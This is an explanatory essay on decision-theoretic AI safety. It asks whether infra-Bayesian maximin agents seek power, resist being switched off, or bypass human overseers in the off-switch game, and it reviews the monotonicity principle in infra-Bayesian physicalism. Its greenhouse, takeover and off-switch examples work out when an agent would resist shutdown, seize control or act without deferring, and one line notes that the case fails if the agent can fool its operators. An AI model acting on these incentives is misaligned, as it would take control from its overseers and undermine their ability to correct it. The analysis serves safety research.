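Control is often only partial. Suppose that after choosing B the agent gets the outcome it wants with probability 1 − ε, but Murphy picks one of the three with probability ε. B is then worth (1 − ε) times the highest utility plus ε times the lowest. The utility of outcome 1 is uniform, so the chance that it falls below the value of B is simply the average value of B:

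> (1 − ε) × 3/4 + ε × 1/4 = 3/4 − ε/2.

The agent prefers B more often than not if ε is below 1/2. If B leads to 99 outcomes instead of three, the formula becomes 0.99 − 0.98ε, which still equals 1/2 at ε = 1/2 but changes faster with ε. At ε = 0.1 the agent prefers B about 89% of the time instead of 70%, and at ε = 0.9 only about 11% of the time instead of 30%. So having more possible outcomes makes B more attractive to a maximin agent that expects to control which one occurs, and less attractive to one that doesn't.

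Option A also had the advantage of certainty, which an agent that holds back may not have. Suppose holding back lets Murphy choose from three outcomes, while taking control lets the agent choose from three different ones. Taking control is worse only if all three of its outcomes are worse than all three of the others, which happens once in 20 times, so the maximin agent takes control the other 19 times. A Bayesian that considers the three outcomes of holding back equally likely takes control five times out of six. If instead Murphy chooses after a takeover and the agent chooses after holding back, the maximin agent takes control only once in 20 times, and a Bayesian that considers the outcomes of the takeover equally likely does so once in six. As with the two factories, whether the maximin agent tends to take control depends on where the hypothesis gives Murphy more choice.

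### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that results of this kind support fears of an AI catastrophe. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would permanently disempower humanity to get what they want, but Turner and colleagues prove only that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown.

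This objection applies equally to maximin agents. The 19 out of 20 utility functions that favour taking control include those that favour it only slightly. Working out how much a maximin agent would give up for control, as with the conservation group, requires a particular utility function and hypothesis, so the counting theorem doesn't help.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also questions whether permuted utility functions have any bearing on what an agent will do. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and that he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most permutations of these values would make a crime his best option. But that doesn't mean he avoids crime by luck, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. An agent that learns its values from reasonably good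 training might be in a similar position. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

I think this is the most damaging objection to the counting argument, and it undermines the 1/4 in the table as much as the 3/4. But part of the case for a maximin agent taking control doesn't depend on counting. Control that only takes options away from Murphy never lowers the guarantee under any utility function, including one a careful designer chose. Thorstad's objection is weaker against this argument. He could reply that a good utility function would treat people's loss of control as bad in itself. A takeover would then introduce a new bad outcome, so it would do more than remove options from Murphy.

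In Thorstad's other main example, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead regard all these states as much the same, then the number of states doesn't matter, and one can't argue that agents will avoid shutdown because it is only a single state.

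The second half of this dilemma is just as serious for maximin agents. If outcomes 2, 3 and 4 always have the same utility, it doesn't matter who chooses among them, and all three rows of the table become 1/2. A maximin agent then has no reason to seek the choice for itself or to avoid leaving it to Murphy.

If the agent does value the states of Dreamland differently, Dreamland may attract a maximin agent more than it would a Bayesian. Designers can make Dreamland completely predictable while the world outside stays uncertain, and predictability raises the utility the agent can guarantee. But if the agent's hypotheses let Murphy decide where in Dreamland the agent ends up, making Dreamland larger will make it less attractive.

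Thorstad (2024) also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about an agent's designers, even though the designers' choices largely determine what the agent will be like. This objection is stronger for infra-Bayesian agents, because their designers choose the hypotheses as well as the utility function. The same four outcomes gave 3/4 or 1/4 depending on what the hypothesis let Murphy do. We can't predict which hypothesis a designer will choose by counting utility functions.

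### Can one always say which position has more power?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he says that an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. An agent that maximises expected utility never does worse when new lotteries are added to its set. If the new set extends the old one in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes does strictly better. On this view free information is a form of power, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. This also holds for an infra-Bayesian agent, whose update rule keeps it to its original plan, as long as gathering the information doesn't give Murphy new options.

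However, for many pairs of sets of lotteries, neither set contains the other, even after the outcomes are relabelled. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose. In the four-outcome version of his example, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and get an even lottery over the other three. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

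An agent that is "easy to please", with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, gets 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. One that is "hard to please", with utilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. So neither position is more useful for agents in general. The middle row of the table has the same weakness, because its figure of 1/2 assumes that utilities are uniformly distributed. If an even lottery decides, the easy-to-please agent prefers option B under a quarter of the permutations of its utilities, and the hard-to-please agent under three quarters. The other two rows hold for any four different utilities.

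Tarsney's objection is stronger for maximin agents, because a position can now be larger either by giving the agent more plans, which can only raise its guarantee, or by giving Murphy more options, which can only lower it. If a takeover adds both, neither position contains the other in the required sense. Suppose holding back gives the agent a single certain outcome, while taking control lets it choose between two rooms, in each of which Murphy picks one of two outcomes. Taking control makes four outcomes reachable instead of one, yet the agent prefers it only 7/15 (about 47%) of the time. With a third room of the same kind, the figure rises to 19/35 (about 54%). The number of reachable outcomes therefore doesn't reliably predict what a maximin agent will choose.

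An important exception is what Tarsney calls "absolute power", the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Every expected-utility maximiser values it as highly as its favourite outcome, and so does a maximin agent, because absolute power leaves Murphy nothing to decide. But the maximin agent may have more to gain from it, since it places a lower value on its present position. Suppose that position is worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on Murphy, while absolute power is worth 1 and a failed attempt is worth 0. A Bayesian that values its position at the midpoint, 0.5, will make the attempt if the chance of failure is below 50%, whereas the maximin agent values the same position at 0.3 and will accept any chance of failure below 70%.

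These figures assume that the agent knows its chance of failure. If its hypotheses let Murphy choose that chance, the agent may not try to gain power where a Bayesian would, just as it stayed with the familiar supplier. Tarsney thinks his results predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less about agents in a world where many others also hold power. For a maximin agent, the chance of success must be good even in the worst case its hypotheses allow.

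One person can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. A maximin agent in the group would believe it had this power only if its hypotheses guaranteed that the others would defer. Otherwise Murphy could make them refuse, and the agent would have a reason to place the order itself, even though nobody was actually going to object.

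## Does the agent have a reason to avoid being switched off?

Even an ordinary agent usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could no longer pursue its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A maximin agent that cares about the later state of the world may have an additional reason. Others make every decision after it is switched off, so it values that future at the worst its hypotheses allow.

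Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse, and its utility is the fraction of plants alive at the end of the year. While it stays on, it can guarantee 0.7. If the operators switch it off, the staff take over, and the agent knows only that between 0.1 and 0.8 of the plants will survive. The maximin agent values shutdown at 0.1, so it would give up to 0.6 of utility to prevent it. A Bayesian agent that expects the midpoint, 0.45, would give up to 0.25. Both agents have a reason to avoid shutdown, but planning for the worst case makes that reason more than twice as strong here.

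As with the supplier's factory, the maximin agent can also be the less power-seeking of the two. Suppose blocking the switch might provoke the operators into cutting the power, so the fraction surviving after resistance could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is then 0 if the agent resists and 0.1 if it is shut down, so the maximin agent lets the operators switch it off. The Bayesian resists because it expects 0.5 from resisting and 0.45 from shutdown.

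### What weakens the incentive

The most direct remedy is a hypothesis that limits how badly things can go under the operators. If the agent knew that the staff would keep at least 0.65 of the plants alive, it would give up no more than 0.05 to stay on. But if the staff could guarantee 0.75, the agent would rather be off and would have a reason to get someone to press the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises two results by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that describe this difficulty. An agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

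Permanent shutdown is a trap, so the agent's designers would have to supply this limit, or the agent would have to learn it by watching what happens when operators switch off other machines.

Another remedy is a utility function that ignores everything after shutdown, so Murphy's later choices no longer matter to the agent. Suppose the agent has ten days left and earns between 0.2 and 0.8 units of utility a day while it is on, and nothing once it is off. A maximin agent assumes 0.2 a day, so it would now give up at most 2 units to stay on, while a Bayesian using the midpoint of 0.5 would give up as much as 5. Pessimism therefore weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown here, because it lowers the value of staying on without lowering the value of shutdown.

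An agent with positive rewards still has some incentive to avoid being switched off, because it gains by collecting more rewards. If the rewards were negative, it would want to be switched off as soon as possible. Designers could try to cancel the incentive by crediting the agent at shutdown with what it would otherwise have earned. The right credit for the maximin agent is 2, and a credit of 5 would make it seek shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an earlier study of how to adjust a utility function so that an agent accepts shutdown. At best, the adjustment made the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

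A short horizon also weakens the agent's reason to avoid shutdown. If the agent cares only about tomorrow's plants, and neglect kills at most 2% of them in a day, shutdown can reduce its guarantee by only about 0.02. This works only if the hypothesis limits what can go wrong in a day. A short horizon also makes the agent less useful, because the agent would have no reason to repair a leak that will kill the plants next month.

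Finally, an infra-Bayesian agent might accept shutdown because its operators can predict its policy. Suppose they install the agent only if they expect it to comply, and there is a 10% chance that they will later switch it off. A policy of complying guarantees 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. A policy of resisting guarantees only 0.1, because the operators never install the agent and the staff run the greenhouse. When someone tries to switch the agent off, the constant *b* still includes the 0.63 that complying contributes from the branch where nobody tries, so the agent complies, just as it pays in the counterfactual mugging. The argument fails if the agent's hypotheses allow it to fool the operators.

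### The off-switch game

So far the agent has had a fixed goal that shutdown would frustrate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot whose goal is to do what a human wants, but it isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once, bypassing the human or disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

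A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0. Deferring therefore gives the robot U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so deferring is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings that Alice prevents.

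Deferring has this value only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's decision depends on U. If the robot already knows U, it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something whenever the human might choose wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. If the human's decision is unrelated to U, deferring is never better than the best alternative, however uncertain the robot is.

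When the robot is fairly confident, even a small chance of human error can stop it from deferring. In another of Neth's examples, Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40 and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. Rob books without asking if the chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2%.

Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, as long as he could ignore it. With an error rate of 2%, hearing the answer and then deciding is worth 40, because he books either way, while letting her decide is worth slightly less. Deferring differs from gathering information because it removes the option of going ahead after a refusal.

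### Uncertain goals and uncertain overseers

In these examples, the robot has definite probabilities for everything. The following calculation, which is not a published result, extends the game by replacing those probabilities with credal sets.

Let the action be worth 1 with probability P and −1 otherwise, and let the human misjudge it with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Acting is worth P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1. If the robot defers, the human allows a good action with probability P(1 − *e*) and a bad one with probability (1 − P)*e*, so deferring is worth

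> P(1 − *e*) − (1 − P)*e* = P − *e*.

Switching off is still worth 0. Deferring is better than acting if *e*, the chance that the human is wrong about the action, is below 1 − P, the chance that the action is bad.

Now suppose the robot knows only a range for P, a range for *e*, or both, and that Murphy can choose any combination. The worst case for acting is the lowest P. The worst case for deferring is the lowest P together with the highest *e*. The table compares a maximin robot with a Bayesian one that uses the midpoint of each range:

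| What the robot knows | Maximin: act, defer | Bayesian: act, defer |
|---|---|---|
| P from 0.6 to 1, *e* = 0.25 | 0.2, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.55 |
| P from 0.6 to 0.8, *e* from 0 to 0.5 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.45 |

In the first row, the robot knows how reliable the human is but is very unsure whether the action is good. The maximin robot defers, and the Bayesian robot bypasses the human. In the second row, the robot knows more about the action's value but little about how often the human errs. The maximin robot bypasses the human, and the Bayesian robot defers.

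The advantage of deferring over acting is 1 − P − *e*. The maximin robot effectively calculates this with the lowest P and the highest *e*, so

> maximin advantage − Bayesian advantage = (half the width of the range for P) − (half the width of the range for *e*).

This is 0.2 in the first row and 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 in the second. A maximin robot is more willing to defer than the Bayesian robot when the ambiguity is about its goal, and less willing when the ambiguity is about its overseers.

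This is awkward for infra-Bayesianism, which was developed partly because an agent can't model other agents as complex as itself. The natural way to represent a human overseer is to leave much of her behaviour to Murphy. If the hypothesis leaves all of it to him, he can make her reject every good action and allow every bad one. With P at least 0.6, deferring then guarantees only −0.4, so the robot acts without asking.

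The robot needs some hypothesis that connects the human's approval with her interests, but it doesn't have to be certain of it. Suppose P is between 0.6 and 0.8, and the robot's prior mixture gives weight *w* to the hypothesis that *e* is anywhere from 0 to 0.5 and weight 1 − *w* to *e* being 0.05. Deferring is then worth 0.1*w* + 0.55(1 − *w*) and acting is worth 0.2, so the robot defers if *w* is below 7/9, or about 78%. With a Knightian union of the same hypotheses, the robot would always act, because its worst case would still include an error rate of 0.5.

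The result can differ when both quantities have wide ranges. If P is between 0.3 and 0.9 and *e* is between 0 and 0.5, acting guarantees −0.4 and deferring guarantees −0.2, so the maximin robot switches itself off. The Bayesian robot defers to the human because it values deferring at 0.35 and acting at 0.2. Switching off is safe in this example, but it leaves the human without help even though the action may well be good.

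### When Murphy also chooses what follows shutdown

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the payoff of shutdown to 0 without loss of generality, because only differences between payoffs matter. This works if shutdown has one known value, but a maximin agent may not know what happens afterwards, as in the greenhouse. Suppose the world after shutdown could be worth anything from −*d* to *d*. A Bayesian that uses the midpoint still values shutdown at 0 and behaves as before. The maximin robot values it at −*d*, so deferring to the human is less attractive, because the human might switch it off.

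The robot that was unsure of its goal had P between 0.6 and 1, with *e* = 0.25. In its worst case, the human correctly rejects a bad action with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and wrongly rejects a good one with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Deferring therefore guarantees 0.35 − 0.45*d*, while acting guarantees 0.2, so the robot defers only if *d* is below 1/3. Even a robot that is very unsure of its goal may bypass a fairly reliable human if its hypotheses allow a bad enough future once it is off. Designers who want a maximin agent to defer would have to limit both how often overseers make mistakes and how much harm can follow a shutdown.

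### Published work on deference and imprecise beliefs

No infra-Bayesian analysis of shutdown or the off-switch game appears to exist. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* covers arbitrary distributions over the robot's beliefs and the human's irrationality, but those distributions are precise. Its main theorem reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

Besides misleading answers, Neth gives another reason an agent might not defer, which is that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes refuse free information. In the earlier example, an agent that updated each distribution separately would rather not see the red light. The full infra-Bayesian update rule avoids this, so this part of his argument could apply only to infra-Bayesian agents that use a simplified rule. Neth also argues that any agent that assigns some probability to updating incorrectly will sometimes have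 reason to refuse information, and that exact updating is too hard to compute in general, even for Bayesians.

His argument about misleading answers applies fully to infra-Bayesian agents, and the second row of the table is a version of it. Designers could respond by giving the agent a hypothesis under which people almost never misreport what they want. Neth objects that an agent with such an unrealistic picture of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. He also points out that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right goal, yet whether the robot defers depends on its prior. Credal sets help a little, because a wide range for P can produce deference without an exact prior over human preferences, but a realistic limit on *e* is still necessary.

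*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) places imprecision in the human's choices instead of the robot's beliefs. The human first sends the robot a list of comparisons between options, from which the robot estimates her utility function. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

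In one version, the human can't distinguish options whose utilities are too close, so deferring has a set of possible values. Benavoli and colleagues consider one rule where the robot defers if the lowest value in the set is at least as good as the best alternative, and another where it defers if the highest value is. The rule that uses the lowest value resembles maximin and can only make deference rarer. But the set reflects only the human's inability to choose, and the robot's beliefs about her utility are still an ordinary probability distribution.

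In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty*, Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. If people have to choose between options they can't compare, they may choose differently each time, and a robot may mistake this for irrationality and defer less. An infra-Bayesian agent has imprecise beliefs, but its preferences are complete because the lower expectation gives every policy a single number. One could instead pair credal sets with a rule that rejects an option only if another is better under every distribution in the set. In the first row of the table, the advantage of deferring ranges from −0.25 to 0.15, so this rule would permit both deferring and bypassing the human, and the robot would have no firm reason to prefer either.

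Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it. A maximin agent could adopt this by ranking policies first by their guaranteed probability of obedience and then by their guaranteed success. That would settle what the agent should do once the operators have ordered a shutdown. But if the agent also used the ranking to plan ahead, even a slight increase in guaranteed obedience would outweigh the whole task. The agent might then spend all its resources protecting the shutdown button from faults and intruders, so the ranking could itself create a control incentive.

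Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that agents that would each accept correction on their own can resist it as a group once each takes the others' strategies into account. Their result doesn't concern maximin agents, but it means that even if one infra-Bayesian agent had no reason to avoid being switched off, several together might.

The closest existing design to a maximin agent that defers is the agent with a human mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). At each step, the agent collects its most probable world-models until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the best worst case among them. It then samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the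 agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's is 0.2 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 0.25. It always defers if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause an event of a given kind, even if its designers can't specify which events they fear. This could cover disabling the agent's off switch if nobody has ever done so, but it gives no protection once someone has. The agent also defers because its designers built in a rule for doing so, not because deferring raises its guarantee. Finally, the proofs assume that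 one of the agent's models describes the world exactly, which is the assumption Kosoy and Appel set out to avoid.

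## What happens when everything unobserved is assumed to be bad?

The greenhouse agent assumed that Murphy would decide what happened after its shutdown. An agent can also assume that Murphy decides much of the present, because it has seen only a small part of the world. This makes no difference if its utility depends only on its own observations, as in most of reinforcement learning. But people care about things they never see, such as whether strangers are suffering, and an AI system that pursued their goals would have to care about those things too. Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the theory to agents of this kind. In its original form, it had the alarming consequence that the agent acts as if no event had negative value.

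### A theory of which programs run

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) starts from a problem with the usual model of an agent. An ordinary agent's hypotheses predict its observations, so a hypothesis counts as simple if it is easy to state in terms of what the agent sees. Suppose a towel covers the agent's camera. The hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever every pixel goes black is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, so the agent takes it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it because the laws of physics don't treat one camera as special.

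Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses therefore describe the universe from no particular viewpoint. Each one covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent locates itself by looking for where its source code is running. This requires the *bridge transform*, a mathematical operation that determines which programs are running if a given hypothesis is true.

Kosoy explained the idea to Daniel Filan in episode 14 of AXRP. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, the test compares how the physical world would look in each case. If it would look the same, nothing shows that the program is running. If it would look completely different, the universe must be running it. In an intermediate case, a lamp might be on with probability 0.9 if the output were 0, and with probability 0.3 if it were 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 (lamp on) plus 0.1 (lamp off), or 0.4 in total,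 so the program runs with a probability of at least 0.6. The test needs credal sets because, with ordinary probability distributions, nearly every program would count as running.

The agent's utility depends only on which programs run and what they output. A selfish agent wants its own source code to receive pleasant inputs, such as the ones it would get from a nice bath. An agent that wants paperclips wants the universe to run the computations that make up a world full of paperclips, and it values a simulation of that world as much as the real thing.

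The number of copies doesn't matter either. Kosoy concludes that a program with a given input either runs or doesn't, because it is unclear what counts as a separate copy. Even if two servers in different rooms are running two copies of an AI, it is hard to say whether a single computer that performs every step twice to catch errors is also running two, or whether thicker wires would change the number.

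### Why no event counts as bad

In the lamp example, the bridge transform gave only a lower limit on the probability that the program was running. It never gives an upper limit below 1, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel accepted this because one can always describe the world in finer detail, first as everyday objects, then atoms, then quantum fields and perhaps something smaller still. A finer description may reveal programs that a coarser one missed. They wanted more detail to narrow the agent's uncertainty, which it could not do if the agent had already ruled those programs out.

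Under the *monotonicity principle*, an agent loses nothing by running a program to which its utility function gives negative value, and gains nothing by stopping one. Murphy may run any program somewhere the agent can't see, so in the worst case every such program is already running, and extra copies don't count. The agent does gain by running good programs, because Murphy leaves them out unless the hypothesis guarantees that they are running.

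In symbols, let K be the set of programs that the agent knows to be running, and let U(S) be the utility of a world that runs exactly the programs in S. The agent values K at

> V(K) = the minimum of U(S), over all sets S that contain K.

Adding a program to K takes away from Murphy every S that lacks it, so V can't fall. For example, suppose a happy life is worth 3, a miserable one is worth −5, and nothing else matters:

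| Lives the agent knows about | What Murphy adds | Actual value of those lives | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The miserable one | 0 | −5 |
| Only the miserable one | Nothing | −5 | −5 |
| Only the happy one | The miserable one | 3 | −2 |
| Both | Nothing | −2 | −2 |

If the agent could create both lives or neither, it would create both, because its guarantee would rise from −5 to −2, even though a world with both lives is worse than an empty one by the agent's own utility function.

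The monotonicity principle makes an agent less likely to refrain from taking power. Suppose a takeover would gain the agent 0.2, end good lives worth 0.1 and cause suffering worth −0.5. An agent that counted all of this would refrain, because the total is −0.4. An agent that obeys the principle ignores the suffering and takes over for a net gain of 0.1. Both agents gain 0.2 from taking control, but ignoring the suffering reduces the reason to refrain from 0.6 to 0.1.

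In other cases the principle weakens the incentive to take control or destroy things. The agent has no reason to seize power to prevent suffering, because nothing it does can reduce the amount of suffering it assumes. An agent that gives suffering negative value also has a stronger reason to burn energy before Murphy can use it. The monotonicity principle removes that reason, because under it no future is worse than one with nothing of value in it.

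For a selfish agent, the principle strengthens the incentive to avoid shutdown. Kosoy and Appel point out that death must be the agent's worst outcome, since a life that ends early is worth only as much as its worst possible continuation. Designers therefore can't make such an agent indifferent to shutdown by giving it the reward it would otherwise have received, unless that is the lowest reward possible. An agent that cares about other things can still accept being switched off if those things survive, because its worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values.

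In Kosoy and Appel's version of a selfish agent, which they call somewhat arbitrary, the best-off copy determines the agent's utility. Extra copies therefore can never hurt the agent, and they help if their lives turn out differently. If each copy has an independent 1/2 chance of a good life, three copies give a 7/8 chance that at least one does well, so the agent has a reason to copy itself. But if the hypothesis lets Murphy make all the copies fail together, the agent gains nothing by making more.

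Kosoy and Appel's most plausible response, in their view, was that only perfect physicalists must obey the principle, and humans aren't perfect physicalists. They also suggested that the formalism is wrong, or that we should accept the principle. Another suggestion was that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so giving some weight to an afterlife might lead it to rank death above the worst outcome. Kosoy was still unsatisfied in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), where she called the principle a "bizarre constraint" for which she had only "wildly speculative explanations".

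They also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that had learned its user's values but obeyed the principle could wrongly choose a future worse than the destruction of everything when destruction was the alternative. But if those were the only options, something must already have gone terribly wrong. The AI could also wrongly create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to do this. A related defence is that an AI would rather spend its resources creating happiness than suffering. This defence works when the two compete for resources, but not when suffering is a by-product of something the AI wants, as in the takeover.

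### Torture and ice cream

David Matolcsi, a critic of the theory, argues that the problem extends beyond physicalism. He assumes only that when an event is repeated, the total harm grows more slowly than the number of repetitions. He finds it plausible that torturing a second perfect clone of someone in exactly the same way doesn't double the harm. The total might grow as the square root of the number of clones, for example, or not grow at all after the first.

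Now suppose that if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child will get an ice cream. The agent knows nothing about the inside of quarks, so Murphy may have filled them with copies of this very torture. Say there are a trillion copies, and the harm is the square root of their number, so that the first torture counts as 1. One more torture then adds

> √(10¹² + 1) − √(10¹²) ≈ 0.0000005.

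Murphy hasn't filled the quarks with copies of this child enjoying this ice cream, because such copies would be good. The ice cream therefore counts in full, and the agent accepts the offer if the ice cream is more than half a millionth as good as the first torture is bad.

If harm grew in proportion to the number of copies, the extra torture would always count as 1. The hidden copies would lower the value of every plan equally, so, like hopeless hypotheses, they would not affect the decision. Matolcsi acknowledges that this would solve the problem. But Kosoy and Appel would have to rework physicalism, which depends on copies not counting, and he thinks needing such a fix would still reveal a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism.

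A Bayesian might also suspect that the universe is vast and full of copies, but Matolcsi sees no reason why it should contain more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. If there are a trillion of each, and the value of ice creams also grows as the square root of their number, one more of either matters less by the same factor, so the Bayesian still refuses. The infra-Bayesian agent accepts because it assumes that Murphy has put only bad things in the part of the universe it can't observe.

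Kosoy replied that the principle follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. The original physicalism assumes this, but infra-Bayesianism in general does not. Suppose an agent's prior mixture gives weight *w* to a hypothesis that rules out hidden copies, under which the torture is worth −100 and the ice cream is worth 1. Under its other hypotheses, the torture makes almost no difference. The agent refuses the offer if 100*w* is greater than 1, so a weight of just over 1% is enough. If the hypotheses were combined in a Knightian union instead, the agent would accept, provided its worst case is one with hidden copies.

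That seems a good answer to the claim that infra-Bayesianism alone leads to the principle. But it requires designers to include some hypothesis that limits what happens out of sight, and the agent may never learn one from experience. An agent can learn that strokes are rare, but it may have no way to check the inside of a quark. In the original physicalism, designers couldn't include such a hypothesis, because the bridge transform adds the possibility of hidden programs to every hypothesis. Kosoy said she had assumed this to get mathematical properties that she conjectures are important for learning, but didn't yet know whether they were necessary.

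### Unbroken chairs and hostile worlds

In the discussion of Matolcsi's argument, one objection was that an agent that assumes the worst until proven wrong would willingly do horrible things, since it would expect even worse otherwise. The reply was that the agent soon learns that many things aren't as bad as they could be. For example, it sees that the chair in its room is not broken and infers that some law must be stopping Murphy from breaking it, and the agent has no reason to break it either.

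This reply works for good things that the agent has observed. Even an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle loses something by breaking a useful chair or ending a happy life. But such an agent would count turning a happy person into a tortured one as no worse than killing that person painlessly, because observing good things doesn't give it a reason to avoid creating bad ones.

The objection is also stronger for places the agent hasn't seen. Suppose a distant town is thriving, but the agent's hypotheses let Murphy ruin the town if the agent leaves it alone. The agent may take over the town, as it took over the unreliable supplier's factory, unless it can first observe how well people there manage on their own.

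The commenter who gave the minefield example thinks the theory misjudges any environment that is already worse than chance, because the agent expects Murphy to make everything as bad as possible. On a test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20% on average, but someone who always chose a wrong answer would score 0. Randomly changing some of that person's answers would raise the score.

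The commenter proposed setting the utility of complete disorder to zero and having Murphy push utility towards zero instead of as low as possible. Murphy would then work against anyone who tried to build a hell. The commenter didn't know how this would affect the theory's proofs, but the agent would lose the guaranteed minimum that was Kosoy's reason for using the worst case. If a plan's value could be anything from −5 to 3, the ordinary Murphy picks −5 and the new one picks 0, but the true result could still be −5.

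The effect on power-seeking is mixed. The agent would worry less about what might happen if it left people in charge, which weakens one reason to take control. But it would also worry less about its own takeover going badly. For example, it would choose a takeover whose value could be anywhere from −5 to 3 over a certain loss of 0.1. The proposal also doesn't combine well with the original physicalism. If Murphy could run any program unseen, he could add enough hidden happiness or misery to bring every plan's total to zero, leaving the agent no reason to prefer any plan.

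### Removing the monotonicity principle

In a later review of her 2023 agenda, Kosoy reported a proposed solution to what she called "by far the biggest issue with the framework". The solution, which Marcus Ogren develops in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), changes both the bridge transform and the condition that a hypothesis must meet.

Under the new condition, a hypothesis can specify a computation's exact result with certainty only if that computation runs somewhere. For example, it can't specify that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing ever depends on the answer. Kosoy describes the condition roughly as two requirements. If one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too, and logically equivalent programs must either all run or none run. Neither requirement forces a hypothesis to allow for hidden copies of everything.

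Ogren calls the original operation the "liberal" bridge transform and replaces it with a "conservative" one. Of the possibilities the liberal transform allows, the conservative one keeps those in which the physical world reveals as little as possible about the results of computations, then adds back only what the new condition requires. In the lamp example, the program runs with a probability of 0.6, where the liberal transform allowed anything from 0.6 to 1. If the program were a person in pain, an agent using the liberal transform would treat the pain as certain whatever it did, while an agent using the conservative transform would put the probability at 0.6 and have a reason to reduce it.

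The agent choosing between creating two lives and creating none would now value an empty world at 0. Creating both lives would lower that to −2, so it would create neither. Ogren also notes that a physicalist agent may avoid simulating a person in detail if running the simulation would be bad, and may predict the person's behavior with rougher methods instead. An agent that obeyed the monotonicity principle would not have this reason to avoid the simulation.

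Kosoy and Appel considered a simpler version of this change in 2021, which kept only the extreme possibilities. They objected that it would no longer fit with finer descriptions of the world, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. For example, an agent might conclude from a description in terms of atoms that nobody is suffering in some region, then have to reverse that conclusion when it discovers smaller structures. With the liberal transform, it would have allowed for the suffering from the start. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces hypotheses that meet the new condition, and that it leaves such hypotheses unchanged. Those results make the definition coherent, but they don't by themselves show that an agent using it can learn well.

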